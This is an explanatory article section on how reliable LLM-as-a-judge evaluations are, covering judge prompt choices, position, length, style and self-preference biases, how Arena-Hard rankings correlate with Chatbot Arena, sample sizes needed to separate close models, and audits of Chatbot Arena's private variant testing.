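*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varied the detail of the prompt, the rating scale and the amount of reasoning across ten recent judge models. According to Yorke, it did not include a rerun with nothing changed, so the effect of a new instruction is hard to separate from ordinary instability.

Yorke's own experiment has that comparison. It tested eight sets of instructions, made by combining three choices: Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, reasoning before the verdict or the verdict label alone, and no description of the task or a sentence calling it coding assistance. These are the results of changing one choice at a time:

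| Change from the default | Change in total score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over plain reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy put first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict label only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The last column subtracts the percentage of outcomes that change when the same setup is rerun, averaged over the two setups being compared. Rerunning changed 5.6% of outcomes for the label-only setup and 21.2% for the default, an average of 13.4%, so 28.2 of the 41.6 points are attributable to the new instructions.

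The instruction to put accuracy first barely changed the total, but it changed more individual outcomes than reruns do. A team that looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the instruction made no difference. The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the maths prompts, which it described incorrectly.

The label-only setup removed the explanation and also the default instructions for the judge to write its own answer and look for mistakes before deciding. Most of the resulting changes were new ties. The share of tied prompts rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. More ties pull a score towards 50, and the candidate's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, so it no longer looked slightly better than o3-mini but level with it.

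The label-only judge may have missed real differences, or the reasoning judge may have reported differences that weren't there. Yorke had almost no answers that could be checked and no human labels, so the experiment can't show which happened. It does show that choosing a judge by its repeatability is risky, because the most repeatable setups called 40% to 50% of prompts a tie. Across all 17 runs of the eight setups, only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome every time.

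In separate runs in May, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with other judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the total by 4.0 points and changed 35.0%. Gemini's kappa with GPT-4.1 was 0.44, compared with 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1. The judge model alone may not explain these differences, because the runs also differed in software and settings, and Gemini's internal reasoning was off. All of Yorke's results come from one pair of models, chosen because they were closely matched. Pairs with a clear winner would probably show fewer changes.

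Ayyagari compared more models and found that changing the judge can also change their order. On the original Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every rerun with Gemini, but only eight held with every judge that tested them. The disagreement could be smaller in normal use, because a length limit cut off some Arena-Hard answers and judges may differ in how much they penalize unfinished answers. Still, a team with money for a second run would probably learn more by changing the judge than by repeating the run with the same judge.

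MT-Bench has a simpler version of the same problem. Its average scores differed by about two points out of ten depending on which of the four judges graded the answers.

### Swapping the order of the answers

Researchers isolate the effect of position by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. In the original 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice to produce pairs of nearly identical answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, but this fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so it had mostly been favouring the name "Assistant A".

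Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges in 2026, using ordinary pairs of MT-Bench answers. Their measure is the distance between one position's share of wins and one half, so 0 means no bias and 0.5 means that the same position always wins. The values ranged from 0.002 to 0.192:

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 |
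| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

With Qwen 3 8B as the judge, the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. Small and cheap models tended to be more biased, but a newer model isn't always less biased, as a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 shows.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, scoring 0.992 and 0.988 for agreement between reruns, where 1 is perfect. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every rerun. A team that validated its judge only by rerunning it could therefore choose one of the most biased.

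Low average bias doesn't guarantee consistency either. A judge that switches to the first answer as often as to the second has an average bias of 0, however often it switches. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted individual reversals. The median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench.

Judges have the most trouble when the answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of verdicts that were inconsistent when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 7% in the easy version to 25% in the hard version for Gemini 2.5 Pro,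 and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat. The hard version is the better guide for a developer comparing two versions of one model.

People were inconsistent in 15% of easy cases and 33% of hard ones. But different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals. The models' figures also include some verdicts that would have changed without a swap, because the models ran at their default temperatures.

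Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by about 16%. Without this step, a judge may value brevity in one comparison and thoroughness in the next. Combining the votes of three different models helped a little, but having several copies of one model debate usually made the results worse.

Arena-Hard judges every pair in both orders, so a fixed preference for the first answer gives each model one win and favours neither, but it makes a real lead look smaller. Suppose a model would win 70% of prompts with an unbiased judge, but on 30% of prompts the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The model then wins 70% of the verdicts on the remaining prompts and half of those on the biased ones, for a total of 64% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5).

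MT-Bench avoids the problem by grading each answer on its own, but a judge's grades don't always match its comparisons. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's grades and comparisons agreed on 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones. Grades are coarse, so some of the mismatch may come from close answers receiving the same grade.

### Making answers longer or more polished

Length is harder to isolate than position, because a longer answer usually contains more information. Zheng and colleagues therefore padded answers with repetition. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded copy before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version better 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

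By 2026, answer length seemed to have very little effect on judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that length bias had become much less of a practical concern, but warned against generalising from one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length. Their limits on step-by-step reasoning could also have affected the result.

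The test also relied on natural differences in length instead of lengthening the answers experimentally, and the answers differed in quality too. If the longer answers happened to be slightly worse, the correlation could be near zero even if the judge favored length, because the two effects would offset each other. The MT-Bench answers also come from 2023 models, whose developers had little reason to tailor answers to an LLM judge. A low correlation on these answers is therefore weak evidence about a model trained to produce long, heavily formatted ones.

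Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, argued that presentation in general dominates Arena-Hard's scores. They had judges rate answers overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models tested, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with the style score (0.999, averaged over four judges), less strongly with correctness (0.88) and only weakly with conciseness (0.11).

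This is less damning than it looks. The same judge gave all the scores, and it may have decided which answer it liked and then marked that answer up for style. A second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers themselves. The researchers altered every answer from their highest-scoring model, a small version of Llama 3 that had come out ahead of GPT-4, and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score it lost:

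| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

Sarcasm is undesirable in an assistant, but for most products a false statement is worse. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that is poor at spotting errors, and the strong judges of 2026 would probably penalise the false facts more. The judge also penalised the compressed answers, although the instructions for rewriting them forbade removing any factual claims and many users might have welcomed the brevity. Other researchers have won comparisons of this kind with answers that had no useful content.

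Li and colleagues responded by adjusting Arena-Hard scores for answer length and formatting, a method called style control. They tested it by trying to raise a model's score through its instructions alone. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer with as much detail as possible, to use as much markdown as possible (symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists), to use no markdown, or to be chatty. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers.

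| Instruction to Llama-3.1-70B | Average length in tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking the model for detail raised its ordinary score by nine points, so it appeared to overtake the baseline even though the model itself had not changed. With style control, the detailed version scored about two points below the original. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash had smaller gains, which also became losses under style control.

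Li and colleagues concluded that nobody can game the adjusted scores through length or markdown. Their conclusion is reasonable for the tricks they tried, but the adjustment covers only length, headings, bold type and lists. A model could still gain from a confident or flattering tone, and Feuer and colleagues' result on sarcasm suggests that tone can matter a great deal.

Style control also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If the 228 extra tokens included a warning or an example that a user needed, the adjustment would discount it along with the rest. The score for the version with more markdown may have fallen to 34.9 because heavy formatting made the answers worse, or because the adjustment overcorrected. Developers should therefore look at both scores. If tuning raises only the unadjusted score, it has probably changed the model's presentation, and developers need evidence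 from the product to know whether users like the change.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is difficult to measure because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and the study had too little data to establish a bias towards their own answers.

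*Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises several later studies, from 2025, that tried to account for the quality of the answers. One used tasks with checkable answers to separate harmful self-preference from cases in which the judge's own answer really was better. Another adjusted for quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family, such as other models by the same company. A third found that judges favour models that behave like them, so a judge from another company isn't necessarily neutral.

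*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, graded all the answers out of ten. The researchers then selected pairs whose grades differed by no more than 0.25 and treated them as equal in quality. Each model judged its own answer against an equal one twice, with the order swapped, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. For comparison, each model also judged equal pairs written by other models, with one answer in each pair chosen in advance as the target.

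Self-preference varied by judge, with eight models favouring themselves, nine favouring others and three close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference score, 0.31, choosing its own answer 74% of the time and the target answer 43% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.23, choosing its own answer 19% of the time and the target answer 42% of the time.

The result depends on whether the pairs were equal in quality. The two graders' scores correlated at only 0.66, although human experts sorted difficult pairs into equal and unequal in the same way about 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues also say that subtracting the comparison rate removes general style preferences, but this claim seems too strong. The target in each outside pair is arbitrary, so a preference for long answers would help the target as often as hurt it. But a judge that prefers long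 answers and also writes them will consistently favour its own without recognising them.

The cause matters little to someone reading a leaderboard, because the judge's own model gets an undeserved advantage either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. Style control should help if the judge is responding to length or formatting, but not if it is responding to a model's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or another model's can bias the verdict in both directions. Arena-Hard labels the answers only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", which should prevent that problem.

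The effect on Arena-Hard's original ranking was small. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, five OpenAI models ranked an average of 0.6 places higher than in human votes, and four Claude models ranked an average of one place lower. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's, the OpenAI models ranked an average of 0.4 places too low and the Claude models 0.5 places too high. Yang and colleagues had each judge pick separate winners for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias of the most affected judges by an average of 31.5%. A team comparing models from two companies would do better to start with a judge from a third company and check the result with another judge.

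## Benchmark rankings compared with Chatbot Arena rankings

A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still put models in the right order, provided its mistakes don't favour particular models. To check the order, researchers rank the same models by benchmark score and by Chatbot Arena votes, then compare the two rankings. This doesn't test whether the votes are a fair reference. The best-known result is a 98.6% correlation for Arena-Hard, which holds under narrower conditions than a reader might assume from the number alone.

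### Spearman correlation, separability and confidence agreement

Spearman correlation measures how far each model moves between two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The formula uses only ranks, so a lead of 20 points counts the same as a lead of 0.2. Li and colleagues therefore calculated a confidence interval for each score. They resampled the judge's verdicts at random 100 times, recalculated the scores each time, and took the range that covered 95% of the results. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap.

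Confidence agreement measures how well a benchmark's ranking matches Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Each pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate them. The final figure is the average over the pairs.

Suppose a benchmark gives four models these scores:

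| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 to 66 |
| B | 56 | 50 to 62 |
| C | 52 | 46 to 58 |
| D | 43 | 37 to 49 |

Chatbot Arena also ranks the four models A, B, C, D, with enough votes to separate every pair. Every rank difference d is 0, so the Spearman correlation is 1.0. But the benchmark's confidence intervals separate only two of the six pairs, A and D, and B and D. Confidence agreement is therefore (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 0.33. Despite the perfect correlation, the benchmark gives a developer very little help in choosing between A and B.

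The overlap test is on the strict side, since two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly.

### The 2024 comparison

Li and colleagues compared the benchmarks on 20 leading models from Chatbot Arena's ranking of 13 April 2024, using votes on English prompts. They reported correlations as percentages, so 93.2% means a correlation of 0.932.

| Measure | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
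|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| Kendall's tau | 64.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Confidence agreement | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard have similar Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena, at 89.9% and 93.2%. With 20 models, this means that a model's rank typically differed from its Chatbot Arena rank by 2.6 places on MT-Bench and 2.1 on Arena-Hard. The difference is larger by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of the 190 pairs of models, MT-Bench put about 34 in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena, and Arena-Hard about 19.

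The large gap is in separability. MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 pairs, while Arena-Hard separated 166. MT-Bench's order was mostly right, but its intervals were so wide that a developer couldn't know which parts of the order to trust. (The paper's text gives MT-Bench's confidence agreement as 22.6%, apparently by confusion with its separability.)

The confidence agreement figures for both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are higher than their separability figures. This would be impossible if agreement were averaged over all 190 pairs, as the paper describes, because a pair that the benchmark can't separate adds nothing to the total. The formula in LMSYS's original announcement leaves out pairs that Chatbot Arena can't separate, and the published figures are consistent with that formula. Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% of pairs, so about 27 are left out. These are the closest pairs, which are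 often the ones a developer most wants to know about.

LMSYS also measured how well each benchmark predicts the human ranking. It converted the benchmark's scores and their uncertainty into a probability that one model ranks above another, then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it's right and 0.81 if it's wrong, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Brier scores were 0.07 for Arena-Hard, 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.11 for AlpacaEval 2.

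For comparison, a random sample of 20,000 human votes on the same models scored 0.08. About $500 of automatic judging, at $25 per model, therefore predicted the full ranking roughly as well as those votes did. This is probably the best result in Arena-Hard's favour, since a developer with an unreleased model has no cheap way to collect 20,000 votes.

### Where the 98.6% comes from

Li and colleagues measured Arena-Hard against several versions of the human ranking:

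| Arena-Hard scores | Human ranking | Spearman | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | All English prompts | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| Unadjusted | Hard English prompts | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Unadjusted | Hard English prompts, with style control | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| With style control | Hard English prompts, with style control | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The 98.6% correlation therefore holds only for hard English prompts, with both rankings adjusted for length and formatting. The paper's abstract mentions neither condition. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* page also gives the figure for version 2.0, a different benchmark with its own prompts, baseline and judges.

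Comparing hard prompts with hard prompts is a fair test of the judge, but it's less useful for predicting how a general assistant will do. Most of what people ask is easier, so the 93.2% figure is a better guide for that purpose. The style adjustment has a similar problem, because a product's users see each answer with its actual length and formatting.

The difference between 93.2% and 98.6% also depends on small changes in rank among 20 models. A model's benchmark rank typically differs from its Chatbot Arena rank by about two places at 93.2% and about one at 98.6%.

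### Changing the judge

All of these results used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 70B instead, the same benchmark matched the ranking for all English prompts much less closely:

| Judge | Spearman | Confidence agreement | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.2% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0% | 66.7% | 83.7% |
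| Llama 3 70B | 70.5% | 65.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 96.5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

Separability barely changes between judges, so it doesn't show whether a ranking is correct. Llama 3 70B separated nearly as many pairs as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its ranking was much further from the human one. The combined judge's figure is probably slightly inflated, because its two members were the best of the four judges on these same 20 models.

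LMSYS examined why Claude 3 Opus did worse as a judge and found that it tended not to rate one answer much better than another and often treated mistakes in code and maths as minor. Claude gave Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, a score of 46.6, while GPT-4-Turbo gave it 23.1. Claude also placed Yi-34B well above the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

Yet on a five-step scale, the two judges' verdicts differed by at most one step 80% of the time. A judge whose verdicts on individual answers look acceptable can still produce a poor ranking. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu et al., 2025) also found that a judge's accuracy on individual answers doesn't always match its usefulness for ranking models. All four judges in the table are long out of date, but a team that changes its judge still can't assume that a correlation measured with the old judge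 will hold for the new one.

### The shared source of the prompts

Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, but two results from Li and colleagues suggest that the benchmark does more than reproduce the site's ranking on the site's own questions.

The Arena-Hard researchers also tested two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts in the same way as the selected ones, with one verdict per prompt. The random sets had Spearman correlations of only 64.7% and 72.5% with the Chatbot Arena rankings, compared with 94.7% for Arena-Hard, even though random prompts are more typical of what voters asked. This suggests that taking prompts from Chatbot Arena is not enough to reproduce its rankings closely. The researchers also applied their selection method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. There, 250 selected prompts reached 91.5%, and 250 random ones reached 45.5%.

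The selection of hard prompts therefore explains much more of the correlation than their source does. But the random Chatbot Arena prompts still separated about 75% of model pairs, not far below Arena-Hard's 80.5% in the same test. On these ordinary prompts, GPT-4-Turbo often ranked clearly separated models in a different order from voters. A company that has a judge model rank models on a random sample of its own traffic could run into the same problem, even though that test seems more realistic.

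Both results still use Chatbot Arena's votes as the standard, so they leave open whether the ranking holds for a particular product.

### The range of models

The 20 models' Arena-Hard scores ranged from 8.6 for Vicuna-33B to 82.6 for GPT-4-Turbo. Pairs of models that are this easy to rank raise a correlation, just as they raise a judge's agreement with people. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that models released far apart in time rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, which produces high correlations.

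A benchmark's correlation with human ratings falls when the models being compared are closer in strength, even if the benchmark is just as accurate. As a rough example, if benchmark scores and human ratings correlate at 0.93, human ratings account for about 86.5% of the variance in scores (0.93²), and the other 13.5% is unrelated to them. In a shortlist of models whose true strengths are spread only a quarter as widely, the related variance shrinks sixteenfold, from 86.5 to 5.4, while the unrelated variance stays at 13.5. The related share is then 5.4 out of 18.9, or 29%, and the correlation falls to 0.53.

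Gao and colleagues confirmed the pattern, reporting that the quality of automatic rankings "declines sharply" when models perform similarly. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how much of the variation in judges' scores comes from differences between the models being tested. On MT-Bench's questions, this share was 4.5% across a broad set of models and 2.8% among ten current frontier models. On Arena-Hard's prompts, it was 19.2% and 15.7%. Arena-Hard therefore kept much more of its ability to distinguish strong models, although its figures come from only 17 of its prompts.

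Anand estimates that a single judge puts neighbouring entries in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. Neighbours typically differed by about a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale, so choosing the wrong one would rarely do harm, but a one-place difference in rank doesn't justify paying more for the fourth entry than for the fifth.

### Checks by other teams

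*Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, July 2024) compared the original Arena-Hard with Chatbot Arena on ten models, most of them strong. Confidence agreement was 75.5%, lower than the 90.9% that Li and colleagues had found. Raju and Jain's team works at SambaNova, an AI hardware company, and was proposing a rival benchmark, whose confidence agreement was 84.4%.

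The drop is less worrying than it looks, because most of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from pairs that Arena-Hard couldn't separate. Ten models make 45 pairs, and Arena-Hard separated 36 of them. A confidence agreement of 75.5% implies that 35 of those 36 matched the human order and one contradicted it. The nine unseparated pairs include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which scored 79.3 and 79.2 on Li and colleagues' leaderboard.

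Raju and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.187 for Arena-Hard, which must be a mistake. At most ten of the 45 pairs could be in the wrong order, so the correlation must be above 0.3.

A comparison of benchmark rankings with Chatbot Arena rankings needs at least about ten models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least that many, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are in them. Even with 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so the comparison can distinguish strong agreement from none but not a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.95.

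Version 2.0 has done considerably worse. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran its 750 prompts (500 hard ones and 250 on creative writing) on 22 newer models and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's scores of 11 September 2025. They used five open-weight judges and tried every model as the baseline. They also had each judge compare every model with every other, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. These are the values of Kendall's tau:

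| Judge | o3-mini as the baseline | All models compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The equivalent tau for the original Arena-Hard in 2024 was 0.80, which means that one pair of models in ten was in the wrong order. The best result with the standard baseline, 0.54, means that nearly one pair in four was in the wrong order.

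The two columns are similar, so o3-mini isn't the main cause. Several other possible causes remain. The models were closer in strength than in 2024, the judges weren't the ones that version 2.0 recommends, and the scores had no style control. Also, two thirds of the prompts were hard technical ones, while the human scores covered text prompts of all kinds. The recommended judges might well do better, but a team using version 2.0 has no good reason to assume that the 2024 correlation still holds.

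A badly chosen baseline weakens the agreement between rankings further. When DeepSeek-V3 judged every model against o3, the strongest of the 22, tau fell to 0.32. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others. The most useful baselines were models of middling strength, such as o3-mini. But the strongest models of late 2026 would probably beat o3-mini on most prompts, and those prompts would not help rank them.

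### How many prompts it takes to separate close models

When two models face the same baseline, a prompt helps to separate them only if they get different verdicts on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call such prompts informative. Suppose model A does better than model B on a share p of the informative prompts. The number needed to detect A's lead is:

$$n = \left(\frac{0.5 \times 1.64 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

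The constants 1.64 and 0.84 set the accepted risks: a 5% chance of declaring a lead that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, between 45% and 61% of prompts were informative, depending on the baseline, so the total is larger than n:

| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 to 1,372 |
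| 60% | 153 | 251 to 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 to 149 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 to 52 |

Version 2.0's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60–40 lead but not a 55–45 one. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, so by the same formula a 52–48 lead would need about 3,900 informative prompts and more than 6,000 in total. A developer with only two or three candidates can avoid some of this waste by having the judge compare them directly, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend.

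More prompts help only up to a point, because judges also differ in which models they like. For one run per judge, Anand's estimate of the smallest detectable difference between two models is:

$$\text{smallest detectable difference} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{a}{P} + \frac{b}{J} + \frac{c}{PJ}\right)}$$

P is the number of prompts and J is the number of judges. The term a measures how much the models' relative standing varies from prompt to prompt, b measures how much it varies from judge to judge, and c measures the remaining variation. Adding prompts shrinks the a and c terms but not the b term.

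Anand estimated these terms by having four judges compare models against GPT-4o-mini in both orders. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 points at 30 prompts and 10.1 at 500. Even unlimited prompts would only lower it to 9.2 points, because of the estimated b of 0.0011. Adding a second judge lowers it to 7.5 points at 500 prompts. In 53 win-rate comparisons from published papers, the median claimed gain was 7.0 points.

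Arena-Hard's own intervals are much narrower, at about two or three points either side of a score. They describe how the score might vary with the same judge, while Anand's figure also accounts for possible disagreement from another reasonable judge. Anand's figure is closer to what a developer needs to know, since users don't always judge answers the way GPT-4-Turbo does. But it is estimated from only 11 models and 19 prompts, after exclusions, and could be quite inaccurate.

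Anand puts the smallest difference that MT-Bench can detect with one judge and all 80 questions at 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 5, or about one point on the benchmark's own scale of 1 to 10. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller, with a median of about 0.3 points. The threshold may be somewhat too high, because the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and MT-Bench's own grading instructions separated models better than the general ones Anand used. Still, a 0.3-point rise on MT-Bench after a round of training gives a developer little reason to believe that the model has improved.

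## Audits of Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation uses Chatbot Arena's votes as the standard, so faults in the votes affect what the figure means. If the site ranks one company's models too high, a benchmark that ranks them correctly will match it less closely and look worse than it is. If voters and LLM judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the two rankings will match more closely and the benchmark will look more accurate than it is. A developer can't tell from the correlation whether a shared bias has raised it.

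### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., April 2025) is the best-known audit of Chatbot Arena and draws on records of about 2 million votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking, and they began to investigate after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few comparisons. Because the site's public data leaves out unreleased models, they ran a script between January and March 2025 that opened 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models who they were.

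"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. The counts are approximate because they rely on models naming their maker correctly, and the team couldn't identify 14 others. Chatbot Arena let companies test variants under code names and published scores only for models that the companies went on to release. A company could therefore test many variants, release the one with the highest score and never reveal the rest.

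Another problem with Llama 4's rank was that Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for chat, which differed substantially from the one it released, as *The Trust Paradox* (2026) recounts. A developer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have put a different model into production from the one that was ranked.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Any score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose a company submits two identical models, and each score is equally likely to be 6 points too high or 6 points too low. The higher score is too high three times in four, so on average it is 3 points too high (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6), although neither model has improved.

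For a model facing evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues give the typical error of a score after n votes as:

$$\sigma \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

That is 11.0 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score in a group of identical models will be too high by these amounts on average:

| Identical models tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
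|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The two sides of the dispute differ only modestly on the size of this effect. For 50 models with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points, using a formula that somewhat overstates the average, while the site's operators estimate about 11.

A few points can change a model's place near the top of the ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so a model that gained 13 points by luck would rise about four places.

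The gain from testing several variants is larger when they differ in quality, as a company's variants do in practice. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average. Chatbot Arena's operators objected that the simulated spread of quality was arbitrary, and that a large gain requires a better model. The second objection is mostly right. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the best score will be about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the model, and the other 4 are luck.

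But the real part of the gain is an improvement in how Chatbot Arena's voters rate the model. A company that picks the best of 27 variants has fitted its release to those voters' tastes, unlike a rival that tested only one. The chosen model may be no better for a bank's customers than the variants it beat.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The operators replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise.

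Luck in the Chatbot Arena rankings has little effect on their correlations with benchmarks. If one of 20 models is four places too high and the four it passed are each one place too low, the Spearman correlation with the true order is still 0.985. Li and colleagues also validated Arena-Hard against a ranking from April 2024, long before Meta tested its 27 variants. Luck matters more to a developer choosing between two models near the top.

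### The reply and the new rules

The operators said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. They also said that larger labs tested more variants because they built more, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues, who found no private models from academic labs, believe that only some companies knew about the option. Both accounts could be true if the policy was public but not widely known.

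The site, by then called LMArena, changed its rules within a month. Its 27 May policy (LMArena, 2025) explicitly allowed every company to test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the error from selecting a lucky variant because they played no part in the selection. If 3,000 old votes put a model 13 points too high, adding 2,000 new ones reduces the error to about 8 points.

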